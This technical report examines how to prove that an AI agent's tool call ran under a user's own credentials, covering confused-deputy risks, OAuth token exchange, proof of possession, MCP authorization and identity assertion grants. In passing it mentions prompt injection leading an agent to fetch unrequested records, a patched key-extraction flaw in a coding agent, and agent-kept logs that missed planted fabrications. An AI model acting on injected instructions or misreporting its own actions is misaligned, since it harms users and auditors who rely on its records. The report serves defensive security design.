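# Cryptographic attestation that an agent's tool call ran with the user's credentials

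## Background: agents, tool runtimes and the identities they act under

An AI agent is software in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out steps, often acting outside the conversation, for example by sending a message, editing a file or looking up a personnel record. Every step runs under some authority, which may be that of the person who asked, the agent's own account, or a shared account that serves a whole company, and the result often looks the same in each case. In remote attestation, a computer's hardware signs a statement about the code it is running. This statement identifies the code but does not by itself establish whose credentials the code used for a particular step. Establishing that also requires tying a credential to the attested code and having reason to trust what the code does with it.

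In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) define agents by their capacity to make decisions and act with limited human supervision. In the design they describe, an agent takes in instructions, gathers context from other resources, processes what it finds, may take an action, and returns a response. It may fetch tools and data for the model several times before answering a single request.

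The model cannot reach a payroll system on its own. It writes a tool call, which is a short structured request with the name of a tool and some arguments, such as "read payroll record" and an employee number. The tool runtime is the software that receives this call, attaches a credential and sends a request to an outside system. That system, the service called, decides whether to allow the request. The tool call need not include a credential, so a complete transcript of what the model wrote may contain no record of the authority behind the request.

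The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a common way to discover external tools and data sources and to exchange requests and results with them. For permissions, it relies on existing identity standards, mainly OAuth, which lets users give software limited access to an account without sharing their password.

Research on how agents' actions reach the machine is recent, and little of it focuses on identity. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers on the subject and found only two mainly about identity and the delegation of credentials. Yet credentials are among the things most exposed in this process. Rashidi describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that let a malicious code repository extract API keys (fixed secret strings that software presents to a service) before the user had confirmed trusting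 the repository. Anthropic has since patched the flaw.

### Principals, credentials and signatures

A principal is the person, agent or service whose authority a request relies on. A credential is data that a principal, or software acting for it, presents to demonstrate that authority, such as a password, an API key or a signed token. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. A delegated token is a signed credential that lets an agent or tool runtime use a limited part of a user's authority, for instance to read that user's payroll record and nothing else. A service account is an identity that belongs to software, often with wider access than any one user has.

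Three cryptographic terms recur in this report. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of some data. Changing the data changes the fingerprint, and it is infeasible to construct other data that matches it. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes over some data. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly that data. A nonce is a number used only once. A party that wants a fresh reply sends a nonce, and the other side includes it in the signed reply to show that the reply is not an old one.

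"The agent's identity" can refer to several things. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four: the trained model; the agent as someone has configured it, with its instructions and tools; the workload, which is one running process on one machine; and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated. One configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once. According to the paper, a workload credential can prove that a trusted process is at the other end of the connection, but it doesn't guarantee what that process will do next. Attestation applies to the workload, while whose credentials a call used is a question about delegated authority.

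Many organisations could not answer that question from their records anyway. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate principals, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. When several agents share a key, the service they call can identify little beyond the key itself.

### Alice's payroll record

Suppose Alice asks her company's AI assistant for her November pay. The model writes a tool call for her payroll record. The company's tool runtime, which runs on a rented cloud server, holds two credentials, either of which would retrieve it. One is a delegated token from Alice that gives access to her own record. The other belongs to a service account that the payroll team set up for month-end reports, and it can read every payroll record in the company.

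The runtime should use Alice's token, but suppose it has expired. One runtime would stop and ask Alice to sign in again. Another, written to reduce failed requests, would retry with the service account. The payroll service returns the same record for either credential, so the assistant gives Alice the same answer whichever one the runtime used.

Alice could test this by asking for the record of a colleague, Bob. If the assistant produced it, she would know that the runtime had used a credential other than her own token. A refusal would prove much less, because the runtime might compare names itself before using the service account. She also couldn't infer from either result which credential the next call would use, since the runtime may choose differently.

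The other parties see more than Alice does, though each of them sees only a part.

| Party | What it can observe | What it cannot tell from that |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Her question, the answer, and perhaps an earlier screen on which she granted the token | Which credential the runtime attached |
| The company running the tool runtime | The runtime's code, settings and logs, and both credentials | Which credential a past call used, if the runtime did not log it |
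| The cloud operator | On an ordinary server, the runtime's memory and disk, and the timing and destination of its traffic | Whether Alice asked for the record, or the company intended the access |
| The payroll service | The request, the credential that came with it, and the sender's network address | Whether Alice asked for anything, and whether the sender of a bearer token is its rightful holder |
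| A later auditor | Whatever records the company and the payroll service kept | Whether those records are complete and unaltered, and whether an entry under Alice's name means Alice or software using her credentials |

The company is in the best position to know whose credentials the tool call used, but an auditor would want to check the company's conduct, and its logs are its own account of events. The payroll service receives the actual credential, so its records are better evidence of which credential was used, but it cannot see the conversation that led to the request. The cloud operator could read the runtime's memory unless the hardware provides a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that protects code and data from the machine's operator.

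The worst arrangement for the auditor is for Alice to give the assistant her password. The payroll service would then log the assistant's requests under her name, just as it logs her own, so the auditor could tell only that someone or something had used her login. An entry under the service account would at least show that software made the request, though not whom the software was serving.

### The confused deputy

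When the runtime uses the wrong account, it does harm if it gives the person making the request access they don't have themselves. Alice loses nothing if the runtime only reads her own record that way. The standard explanation of how the harm happens is Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a special permission, the "home files license", to write anywhere in that directory. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned that file's name supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in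 SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing data.

Hardy finds the obvious repairs inadequate. The compiler could not refuse every file in another directory, since users had good reasons to write to some of them. Checking for the billing file's name would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX unprotected. The code that wrote the output was correct until the compiler received the new permission. Hardy concludes that the underlying fault was that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file.

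Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats" by selecting one of its two authorities before opening a file. Under the user's authority, the request to write over the billing file would have failed. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and not all permissions concerned files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a file name alone would not open anything. Hardy was by then senior architect at Key Logic, which had built an operating system based on capabilities, so he was not a neutral judge of the remedy, but his diagnosis of the problem does not depend on it.

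The company's tool runtime is in the same position as the compiler. Its service account corresponds to the home files license, and Alice's token corresponds to the authority of the user who ran the compiler. If Alice asks for Bob's record and the runtime passes on Bob's employee number under the service account, the payroll service receives a request from an account that is authorized to read that record. This can also happen without Alice intending it, if the agent picks up Bob's number from a document in which an attacker has planted instructions (prompt injection).

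A runtime that serves many people may hold tokens for several hundred employees as well as the service account, and for each call some code has to match the right token to the right conversation. An error there could send Alice's request out under Bob's token, and the payroll service would have no reason to reject it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online login, treats agents that act for multiple users as a separate use case. For MCP in particular, *Security Like It's 1977*, a post from the security software company Semgrep, quotes a Red Hat analysis warning that an MCP server should act with the user's permission, but that whether it does "depends on the implementation". The protocol therefore leaves room for a runtime to act under the wrong authority, as the compiler did.

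Giving the runtime only Alice's token while it handles her call would remove most of the danger, and is close to what Hardy recommended. But many companies will still want the runtime to have access to the service account for reports and overnight jobs. The runtime's code then determines which credential is used. Attestation is relevant because an outsider who wants to know how the code does this has to find out which code was running.

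### How NIST frames the problem

In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked the public how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle delegation when an agent acts "on behalf of" someone, and how to trace an agent's actions back to a human authorisation. They also asked whether agent identities should be tied to particular hardware or software, and how anyone would enforce that. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to co-author Galluzzo's conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). It covers only agents inside an enterprise, such as Alice's assistant, where the organisation has some control over both the agent and the systems it reaches. Unknown agents arriving from outside are beyond its scope.

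NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, draws on those comments and is more definite. Fisher and Galluzzo first object to people handing their own credentials to agents, because this weakens non-repudiation, the property that a party cannot later deny having taken an action. Non-repudiation matters most in areas such as financial transactions and health records. They also object to agents that run on a user's own machine under the user's account, since such an agent can impersonate the user and act with all of that user's access. They say that bearer tokens and fixed API keys do not prove identity, because any person or service that obtains one can use it.

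The post's remedy is to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. The payroll service's log could then show that the assistant acted for Alice. Today it might show only Alice or only the service account. NIST considers existing standards sufficient for many such cases within a company. It is less confident about consumer services, which have little control over the agents that contact them and may struggle to tell an agent from a person.

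In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. In October, Booth published a second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), written with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy.

The August post mentions hardware only briefly, as one reason many people expect cloud deployments to be more secure than local ones. It is mainly about which identities and credentials an agent should have, and a company could follow that advice and still have the problem with Alice's record. An assistant may have its own registered identity, correctly bound to Alice, but run on a tool runtime that also holds the service account's key. The runtime may still use that key when Alice's token expires.

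## What it means to say a call ran with the user's credentials

Suppose the company tells an auditor that its assistant read Alice's payroll record "with Alice's credentials". That could mean that Alice once agreed to a consent screen, that the tool runtime had her token in memory, or that the payroll service accepted her token for this one request. Any of these can be true while the others are false. After reviewing 89 sources on the subject, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, conclude that one has to ask whose authority a system exercised, for what task and within what limits, as well as which credential it used. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) similarly separates identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits how much authority passes to the agent.

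The statement also has to be about a single call, because the same agent may use an employee's credentials for some calls and not for others. In *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, Stevens (2026) describes a company agent with four tool servers and chooses the authority for each separately. The agent searches documents as the employee, queries a data warehouse as itself, and reaches a ticketing vendor with a token that the employee granted there. For email, it only proposes a message, and a separate backend sends it after an employee approves.

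### Five claims

The definitions below concern one tool call, made by one tool runtime for Alice, and one credential that is supposed to carry her authority.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Issuance | An authority that the payroll service trusts issued a credential that lets this agent or tool runtime act for Alice, with no more access than Alice has |
| Possession | At the moment of the call, the tool runtime could exercise that credential: it could present it, with any signature the payroll service demands |
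| Use | The payroll service accepted this particular request under that credential |
| Exclusivity | No other credential contributed to the result, whether by supplying data or by supplying a permission the request needed |
| Approval | Alice approved this particular action |

Issuance does not guarantee possession. Suppose Alice's token works only with a private key stored on the company's server, and the company replaces the server overnight without copying the key. The authority issued the credential, but the runtime can no longer produce the signature that the payroll service requires.

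A runtime can also have Alice's token in working order and still try the service account first. Possession then holds and use fails.

An assistant can use the user's credentials without relying on them exclusively. Suppose the payroll service accepts Alice's token and returns her record, and the assistant adds that her pay is slightly below the median for her grade. The runtime calculated that median from everyone's records, which it read with the service account. The payroll service's log entry for Alice's request would be accurate, but part of the answer came from access she doesn't have.

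A call can meet every earlier condition and still lack the user's approval. For example, Alice asks how much leave she has left, and a prompt injection leads the agent, using only her token, to read her payroll record as well. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that an agent can take the same action in two runs and be acting legitimately in only one, because legitimacy depends on who gave the instruction and for what purpose.

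The later claims in the table do not imply the earlier ones. In Stevens's email design, the employee approves the message but the agent never has a mail token, so the approval claim is true and the possession claim is false. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence.

### Hard cases

Some systems let a trusted service account make requests in a user's name. Kubernetes' *User Impersonation* describes how this works in that system, which is widely used to run software across many machines. The account logs in with its own credential and puts the user's name in a request header. The server checks that the account has permission to impersonate that user, replaces the account's identity with the user's, and then allows or denies the request as if the user had made it.

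If the payroll service worked this way, Alice's permissions would limit the request, but only because the runtime wrote her name in the header, and it could have written Bob's instead. Alice need not have granted anything, so the issuance and use claims both fail. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1992) has separate notation for requests made with and without proof of delegation. "B quoting A" means that B reports a request from A, without necessarily proving that A delegated anything. "B for A" means that B makes the request with certificates of A's delegation. A name in a header is an example of quoting. The payroll service may have good reason to believe the name, but it is trusting the service account.

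A runtime might read the whole payroll table as an administrator, discard every row except Alice's, and give her the correct answer. The use claim fails here too, because the payroll service accepted the administrator's credential. Only the runtime's filter prevents Alice from seeing other employees' pay.

Real designs can be harder to classify because one service may check the user's token without passing it on. *When AI Agents Call AWS, Who Does AWS Think They Are?* (Ellin, 2026), a post for the access-control company Teleport, describes a gateway that verifies the user's signed token and then discards it. Another component copies the user's name into the arguments of the tool call, and the tool looks up only the orders under that name. The gateway accepted the user's token, but the order database received only a query with a name in it. A use claim therefore has to specify which service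 accepted the credential.

van Leeuwen (2026), in *On-Behalf-Of*, a post for the software company Diagrid, proposes something similar for databases that cannot read tokens: a policy layer in front of the database reads the user's token and allows or refuses the action. If the payroll team runs that layer, and nothing can reach the database around it, it is reasonable to treat the two together as the service called, and the use claim can hold. A filter inside the company's tool runtime doesn't qualify, because there the party making the request is also the one checking it.

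Bob asks for the company's pay bands, and the runtime fetches them with his token and caches the reply. When Alice later asks the same question, the runtime gives her the cached copy. No request reached the payroll service for Alice, so the use claim has no call to refer to. Exclusivity also fails, because Bob's credential produced the whole answer. This is harmless if everyone may see the pay bands, but it is a leak if the cached reply was Bob's own record.

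A runtime may also store the authorization itself and send Alice's request under Bob's token. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) checked 6,137 MCP servers for this kind of fault. The study's software traced each server's code from an incoming tool call to a sensitive operation. Where the code was inconclusive, the software made calls to see whether they succeeded on an existing authorization. Authorization was missing, cached or reused in 2,846 servers, or 46.4%. That figure includes servers with no checks, so it doesn't show how often one person's token is used for another person's request.

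A thief copies Alice's bearer token while it is still valid and calls the payroll service from another machine. The service accepts the token, so the use claim holds, and the possession claim holds for the thief's software. The issuance claim fails because the authority issued the token for the company's runtime. An auditor who finds Alice's token in the payroll log would be wrong to conclude that the company's assistant made the request.

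A thief can also exchange a stolen token for new ones if the server doing the exchange doesn't authenticate whoever is asking, as Jones, Nadalin and colleagues warn in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the internet standard for this process. Proof of possession, in which the sender signs with a private key tied to the token, stops a thief who has copied only the token, but not one who controls the runtime and can make it sign.

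If Alice revokes her grant five seconds before the runtime uses the token, a payroll service that checks only the signature and expiry time will still accept it. The use claim is then true even though Alice's permission had ended, so the issuance claim has to be that the authority issued the credential and that the grant was still in force when the runtime made the call. Revocation can also miss tokens obtained by exchange. Jones and colleagues note that an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, and that passing on a revocation is up to each implementation.

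A service that asks the issuer whether a token is still active can get this wrong too. OSV's *CVE-2026-11717*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, concerns MCP Toolbox, a tool server in Google's public code repositories. MCP Toolbox rejected a token if the issuer's reply marked it as inactive, but accepted the token if the reply left out the "active" field. The use claim concerns whether a service accepted the credential, and acceptance doesn't establish that the credential was valid.

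**A call that needs both Alice's and the agent's permission.** If the payroll service requires a credential from both Alice and the agent, the agent's credential contributes to the result, so the call fails the exclusivity condition defined above even though nothing has gone wrong. The claim should then be that no credential outside a stated set contributed, and here the set contains Alice's credential and the agent's.

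Requiring two credentials doesn't automatically narrow access. Abadi and colleagues write a joint request as A ∧ B, and in their logic the pair is at least as powerful as either member. If the payroll service's rules let the agent read every record, Alice and the agent together may read every record. To confine the agent to what Alice may see, the service has to check separately that each of them has permission. A newer mode of impersonation in Kubernetes comes closer to this. The impersonating account needs permission to impersonate the particular user and to perform the particular action while doing so, and the user must have access as well. If the account lacks those newer permissions, the server checks for the older, unlimited impersonation permission instead.

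### Delegation and impersonation

Jones and colleagues distinguish two ways software can act for a user. In impersonation, the software receives the user's rights within some limits, and the service can't tell it from the user. In delegation, the software keeps its own identity, and the token names the user as its subject and the software as the current actor. Software that submits only the user's token for exchange can obtain only an impersonation token. To get a delegation token, it must also submit a token identifying itself, and the issuer may still decline to name both parties.

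For an auditor, an impersonation token has the same drawback as giving the assistant Alice's password, because only her name would appear in the payroll log. The use claim would still be true, and "with Alice's credentials" describes the arrangement well. A delegation token would support the same use claim and also identify the assistant.

Van Leeuwen, whose employer sells a system for issuing delegation tokens, says that an agent acting only as itself needs the combined permissions of everyone it serves, and that the services it calls don't learn who asked. Delegation instead limits each action to one person's rights while keeping the agent visible. *AI-Auth* (2026), an early draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, also requires the user to delegate authority to the agent. Services then use the user's identity both to decide on access and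 in their audit records. How to express this in a token is less settled. In another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) finds that existing standards supply the parts but no consistent way to represent the agent across different kinds of token.

Names do not reliably show which arrangement a product or feature uses. Kubernetes's impersonation feature writes both the account and the impersonated user to its audit log, so the account remains visible there, but the feature involves no grant from the user.

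### Okta's payroll test

Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) describes a test on a finance server with three permissions: reading one's own pay, reading everyone's pay, and changing anyone's pay. Okta sells identity products, including the one that did better in the test, and helped write the protocol that product uses.

The three users were an engineer entitled to the first permission, a compensation planner entitled to the first two, and the chief financial officer, who was entitled to all three. For each user, the agent requested the first permission, then the first two, then all three. Okta ran these requests with the agent registered in two ways. In one, it was an ordinary service application that exchanged the user's token for a token to the finance server. In the other, it had its own identity and used a protocol called Cross-App Access, which produces tokens naming both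 the user and the agent.

The service application received every permission it requested. It could read and change every salary in the company when acting for the engineer, and change salaries when acting for the planner. When the agent had its own identity, the authorization server, which issues the tokens, refused those three requests and granted the rest. The chief financial officer, who served as a control, got all three permissions under both arrangements.

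The excessive tokens still named the engineer as their subject. A finance server that checked the signature and the name would have found a genuine token for the engineer, with permission to read every salary. The issuance claim above therefore includes a limit to the user's own access. Without that limit, the first four claims could all hold for a request that let the engineer's agent read the chief executive's salary.

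Okta attributes the difference to the identity model, which it describes as the only thing that changed, but the two arrangements also led the authorization server to make different checks. By Okta's account, the server checked the service application's requests only against the application's permissions, whereas for the agent with its own identity it also considered what the user was entitled to. The test is good evidence for checking the user's entitlements before issuing a token, but weaker evidence that an agent needs a separate identity, since a company could presumably add the same check for a service application. Okta published decoded tokens and error messages, which show what access the agent could obtain but don't show it reading any salaries.

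### Who can check the use claim

Access control traditionally relies on a reference monitor (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992), a guard that examines each request for an object and decides whether to grant it. The payroll service has such a guard in front of Alice's record. The service can check the use claim directly because it has the request, the credential and its own decision at the same moment.

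The payroll service can check only the credential it receives. If an MCP server with its own login stands between the agent and the payroll service, the payroll service authenticates that server and, as Huang and colleagues describe, cannot see the agent behind it. It can then confirm that it accepted the MCP server's credential, but not that the request was made for Alice.

Alice sees only the answer. The company could show her the token, and its signature would support the issuance claim. The runtime could also sign a fresh nonce with the key the token is bound to, which would support the possession claim. Neither signature would give her evidence about the request that fetched her record, because a token contains no history of its use.

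An auditor who reviews the call later has the same difficulty. The auditor needs either a record from the payroll service or a statement from the runtime, and a reason to believe whoever produced it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) includes this requirement in its definition of an auditable claim, which must specify the policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding.

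### Why no token can establish exclusivity

Exclusivity is a claim that something did not happen, so one exception refutes it. If the payroll log shows that the runtime used the service account to fetch part of Alice's answer, the claim is false, even if many other records are missing. Supporting the claim is much harder, and Zhao's short proof for claims of this kind applies here.

A runtime could send one request with Alice's token and answer from the reply. It could also send that request plus another with the service account, use data from both replies, and keep no record of the second request. Alice's token, its signature and the payroll service's acceptance of it are identical in both cases, but the exclusivity claim is true only in the first. Any rule that looks only at the token and its acceptance must give the same verdict for both, so it can't correctly declare the claim supported.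 More valid tokens don't help, because each is evidence only about its own request.

Signing the runtime's log doesn't fix this, because a signature protects the entries in the log but doesn't reveal that the runtime left one out. Zhao cites an experiment in which an agent's software kept a log about itself. The log was protected by a hash chain, where each entry includes a hash of the one before. The chain flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, whereas a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

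Evidence supports exclusivity only if it would have looked different had the runtime used another credential. One possibility is a complete record from every service the runtime could reach, going back far enough to cover whatever was in its cache. Such a record is hard to get when the runtime calls dozens of services, some of them run by other companies. The other possibility is evidence of which credentials and stored data the runtime had and what its code could do with them.

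## Delegated tokens: what a signature says about user and agent

A token cannot establish exclusivity, but it can be good evidence for some other claims. In OAuth, the tool runtime gets its token from an authorization server, which signs a statement of who the user is, which software is acting for them, and what that software may do. The payroll service can check the signature by itself. How strong the resulting evidence is depends on where the authorization server got each part of the statement.

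### Exchanging Alice's token

The token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues describes how software can trade one token for another. For Alice's payroll call, the exchange could go like this:

1. Alice signs in to the assistant, and the runtime receives a token that identifies her.
2. The runtime authenticates itself to the authorization server. It sends Alice's token as the "subject token" and the assistant's own token as the "actor token", along with the address of the payroll service and the permission it wants.
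3. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides, under its own rules, whether this assistant may act for Alice at the payroll service.
4. If so, the server signs a new token and returns it to the runtime.
5. The runtime attaches the new token to its request for Alice's record.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "alice@company.example",
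  "act": { "sub": "hr-assistant" },
  "aud": "https://payroll.example",
  "scope": "payroll.read.self",
  "exp": 1796119500
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the authorization server, the subject (`sub`) is Alice, and the actor (`act`) is her assistant. The audience (`aud`) is the service that should accept the token, and the scope lists the permissions. The expiry time (`exp`) is 10:05 UTC on 1 December 2026, written as seconds since the start of 1970.

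The signature covers all six fields, so the authorization server formally attests to all of them. However, it has first-hand information about only some of the fields and gets the rest from other sources.

| Field | Where the authorization server gets it | What the payroll service is relying on |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Its own name | Having the server's genuine public key |
| Subject | Alice's token, which a different issuer may have signed | Whoever checked that it was Alice signing in |
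| Actor | The assistant's token | Whoever issued that token, and the company's care in protecting it |
| Audience | The runtime's request, if the server agrees to it | The server's rules |
| Scope | The runtime's request, if the server agrees to it | The server's rules about what Alice and the assistant may do |
| Expiry | Its own choice | The server's judgement of how long is safe |

In the standard's delegation example, an outside issuer has signed both the user's token and the actor's token, and the authorization server copies the two names into its own token. The user's token also has a `may_act` field, which identifies a party allowed to act for the user. An authorization server can check this field before it approves an exchange, but the standard does not require tokens to include it. Without it, the actor field shows only that the server's rules allowed the actor to act for the user,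 and the user may have had no part in that decision.

The standard by Jones and colleagues doesn't specify who must trust whom, and it leaves the signing of tokens to the local policy of the organisations that use it. The new token doesn't have to grant narrower access than the original. A runtime that lists two services and two permissions in one request is asking for both permissions at both services. The exchange also normally leaves the original token valid, so the runtime then has two credentials for Alice.

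### Bearer tokens and proof of possession

The example above is a bearer token, so a stolen copy would pass the payroll service's checks of its signature, issuer, audience, expiry and scope. Two further standards add proof of possession by tying a token to a private key.

One of them uses TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. Normally only the server presents a certificate when a connection opens. In *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, Campbell, Bradley and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the client also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key. The authorization server puts a hash of the client's certificate in the token. When the runtime later connects to the payroll service, the service must check the certificate from that connection against the hash and reject the request if they don't match.

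The payroll service has to ask for the certificate before it sees the token, because the token arrives only after the connection is set up. Campbell and colleagues therefore expect a service either to demand certificates for everything it hosts or to keep its protected data at a separate address. They also say that if a client registered for bound tokens requests one over an ordinary connection, the authorization server may refuse or issue an unbound token. An auditor should therefore check the token itself as well as the company's settings.

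Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, put a signature in each request instead. The runtime chooses a key pair and demonstrates to the authorization server that it holds the private key. The server puts a hash of the public key in the token. With every later request, the runtime sends the token and a short signed message called a proof. The payroll service has to check that:

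- the request has exactly one proof, of the right type, with a signature that matches the public key inside it;
- the proof contains the method (such as GET, for reading) and web address of the actual request;
- the proof is recent, and contains the service's nonce if the service supplied one;
- the token hash in the proof matches the token that came with it;
- the public key in the proof matches the key hash in the token.

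The token hash matters when a runtime uses one key for many people's tokens. Fett and colleagues explain that without the hash, someone who captured a proof made for one user's token could send it with another user's token, and the request would then have the second user's access. The hash does not protect against mistakes by the runtime. If a bug matches Alice's conversation to Bob's token, the runtime will sign a valid proof for Bob's token.

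A proof doesn't cover the request's body, most of its headers, or anything after the question mark in its URL. If the runtime puts the employee number there, a proof made for Alice's number would also match a request for Bob's. TLS normally stops outsiders from altering a request in transit, which limits the risk of exploitation. But an auditor who later reads the saved proof can't tell from it which employee's record the runtime requested.

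A DPoP proof without an unpredictable nonce from the server is weak evidence that the sender had the key at the time of the call, because the sender chooses the timestamp and can sign proofs in advance. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a bank computer, then uses them later on another machine, outside the bank's audit controls. The request then shows only that the sender has a proof. The nonce prevents this because nobody can sign it before the server supplies it.

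The service must also perform the checks. Fett and colleagues expect that a service that does not support DPoP would accept a key-bound token as an ordinary bearer token. An auditor who finds a key hash in Alice's token therefore needs to know whether the payroll service checked it.

### What MCP requires

In MCP, the application that runs an agent contains an MCP client, which sends tool calls to an MCP server. The server carries them out, often by calling another system. In Alice's case, the MCP server is the tool runtime if it attaches the credential for the payroll service.

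The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Authorization* specification makes authorization optional, but implementations that support it over HTTP should follow the specification's OAuth-based rules. The client must send its token in a bearer header with every request. When it requests a token, it must specify which MCP server the token is for, even if the authorization server doesn't support this restriction. The MCP server must check that the token was issued for that server, and must not accept or pass on any other token.

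These rules prevent an MCP server from using a token it received to access another server that follows them. They protect less against token theft. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* warns that an attacker with a stolen token can make requests that "appear legitimate to resource servers". It calls for secure storage and recommends short-lived tokens, which give a thief less time to use them.

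A token can be valid under these rules without involving a user. The specification also provides for clients that act on their own behalf, and such a client could present a token for the assistant or for a service account. Even when a client acts for a user, its tokens can gain permissions during a session. If a server rejects a request for lack of permission, the client should ask for a new token, and it must request its earlier permissions along with the new ones so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. If Alice's assistant reads her pay and then changes her bank details, its next token may allow both, even if her next question is about holidays.

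The OAuth rules don't cover local servers, which an MCP client can start as programs on the same machine and exchange messages with through standard input and output (stdio). The specification says these servers should take their credentials "from the environment", which in practice often means an API key stored in a setting. The key might be Alice's or one that the whole company shares. In either case, the MCP messages need not contain a token identifying her, so neither the server nor an auditor could use them to check the issuance claim.

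### How Alice's identity gets lost at the second hop

Suppose the MCP client has a token with Alice as its subject and the company's MCP server as its audience. The client sends the token with the tool call, and the MCP server can confirm that the request carries her authority. The MCP server then has to call the payroll service. It can't forward Alice's token, because the rules forbid it and the payroll service isn't its audience.

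The ban is useful because if the payroll service accepted tokens intended for other services, any of those services, or anyone who broke into one, could use Alice's token to read her pay. For the second request, the Model Context Protocol requires "a separate token, issued by the upstream authorization server", meaning the server that the payroll service trusts.

The MCP rules don't specify whose authority the second token should carry. An MCP server that logs in to the payroll service with a service account complies with the ban on forwarding tokens. The payroll log would then show the service account, and only the MCP server's own records would connect the request to Alice. An auditor could find a correct token for Alice at the first hop and wrongly treat it as evidence for the use claim at the payroll service.

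Token exchange can carry a user's identity from one server to another. In an example by Jones and colleagues, a server receives a user's token, exchanges it for a new one that lasts one minute, and uses the new token to call a backend service. The server doesn't send an actor token, so the new token is an impersonation token and identifies only the user.

If the company's MCP server did send an actor token, the actor field in the payroll token could look like this:

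```
"act": {
  "sub": "company-mcp-server",
  "act": { "sub": "hr-assistant" }
}
```

The outer name is the current actor, and the inner name is the one before it. Under the standard, the payroll service must ignore earlier actors when it decides on access. Once the MCP server is the current actor, a rule at the payroll service to keep this assistant away from salary data would have no effect, so the authorization server would have to apply the rule during the exchange.

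Even as a record, the list of actors depends on the authorization server that wrote it. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating the list across several exchanges. Their draft proposes six ways to do this, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose.

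### Identity assertion grants

Token exchange is simplest when one authorization server handles every hop. If an outside vendor runs the payroll service, the vendor will have its own authorization server, which may not trust tokens from the company's server. It probably trusts the company's single sign-on system, because employees use that to log in to the payroll website.

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) builds on that existing trust. After Alice signs in to the assistant, the assistant sends evidence of her sign-in to the single sign-on system and receives a signed grant, called an ID-JAG, addressed to the vendor's authorization server. The assistant exchanges the grant there for an access token to the payroll service. The vendor's server can still refuse the grant or limit the access. This is the Cross-App Access protocol that Okta,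 Parecki's employer, used in its payroll test.

Every ID-JAG must identify the user and the client application. The actor field is optional, and Parecki and colleagues leave it to later specifications to define how a server should validate an actor token and whether the grant should include its contents. They warn that a client could combine a user's valid token with an unrelated actor token and so overstate the actor's authority, and they say that the client's identity cannot substitute for the actor's. Okta's tokens identified both the user and the agent, but another company could follow this draft and issue grants that identify only Alice and an application.

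The vendor's server does not need to ask Alice for consent because it relies on the single sign-on system's decision. This suits a company that wants to control which applications can connect to each other. The single sign-on system may also accept a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new tokens, instead of recent evidence of sign-in. An assistant could then keep obtaining genuine grants for Alice after she has stopped using it. This is convenient for overnight work, but it means that a new token is not evidence that Alice made a new request.

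ID-JAG requires a new grant for each hop, because an application can't reuse a grant at a different authorization server. To get one, the application needs evidence of Alice's sign-in or a refresh token from the single sign-on system. An MCP server that has received only an access token has neither, so for the second hop the company would have to connect that server to its single sign-on system or use another method.

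Under the draft, a grant can also be bound to a key through DPoP. If it is, the vendor's server must reject the grant unless the client proves that it holds the key. The server may still issue an ordinary bearer token in return, so a company that wants protection for the payroll request itself has to check which type of token the vendor issues.

### Transaction tokens

A request inside an organisation often passes through several services. In *Transaction Tokens*, Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026) propose a token that carries the user's identity, the workload's identity and the authorization context through all of them. If the payroll service belonged to Alice's company, it could receive her identity no matter how many internal services handled the request first. The design assumes a trusted domain, so an outside payroll vendor would need something else, such as an ID-JAG.

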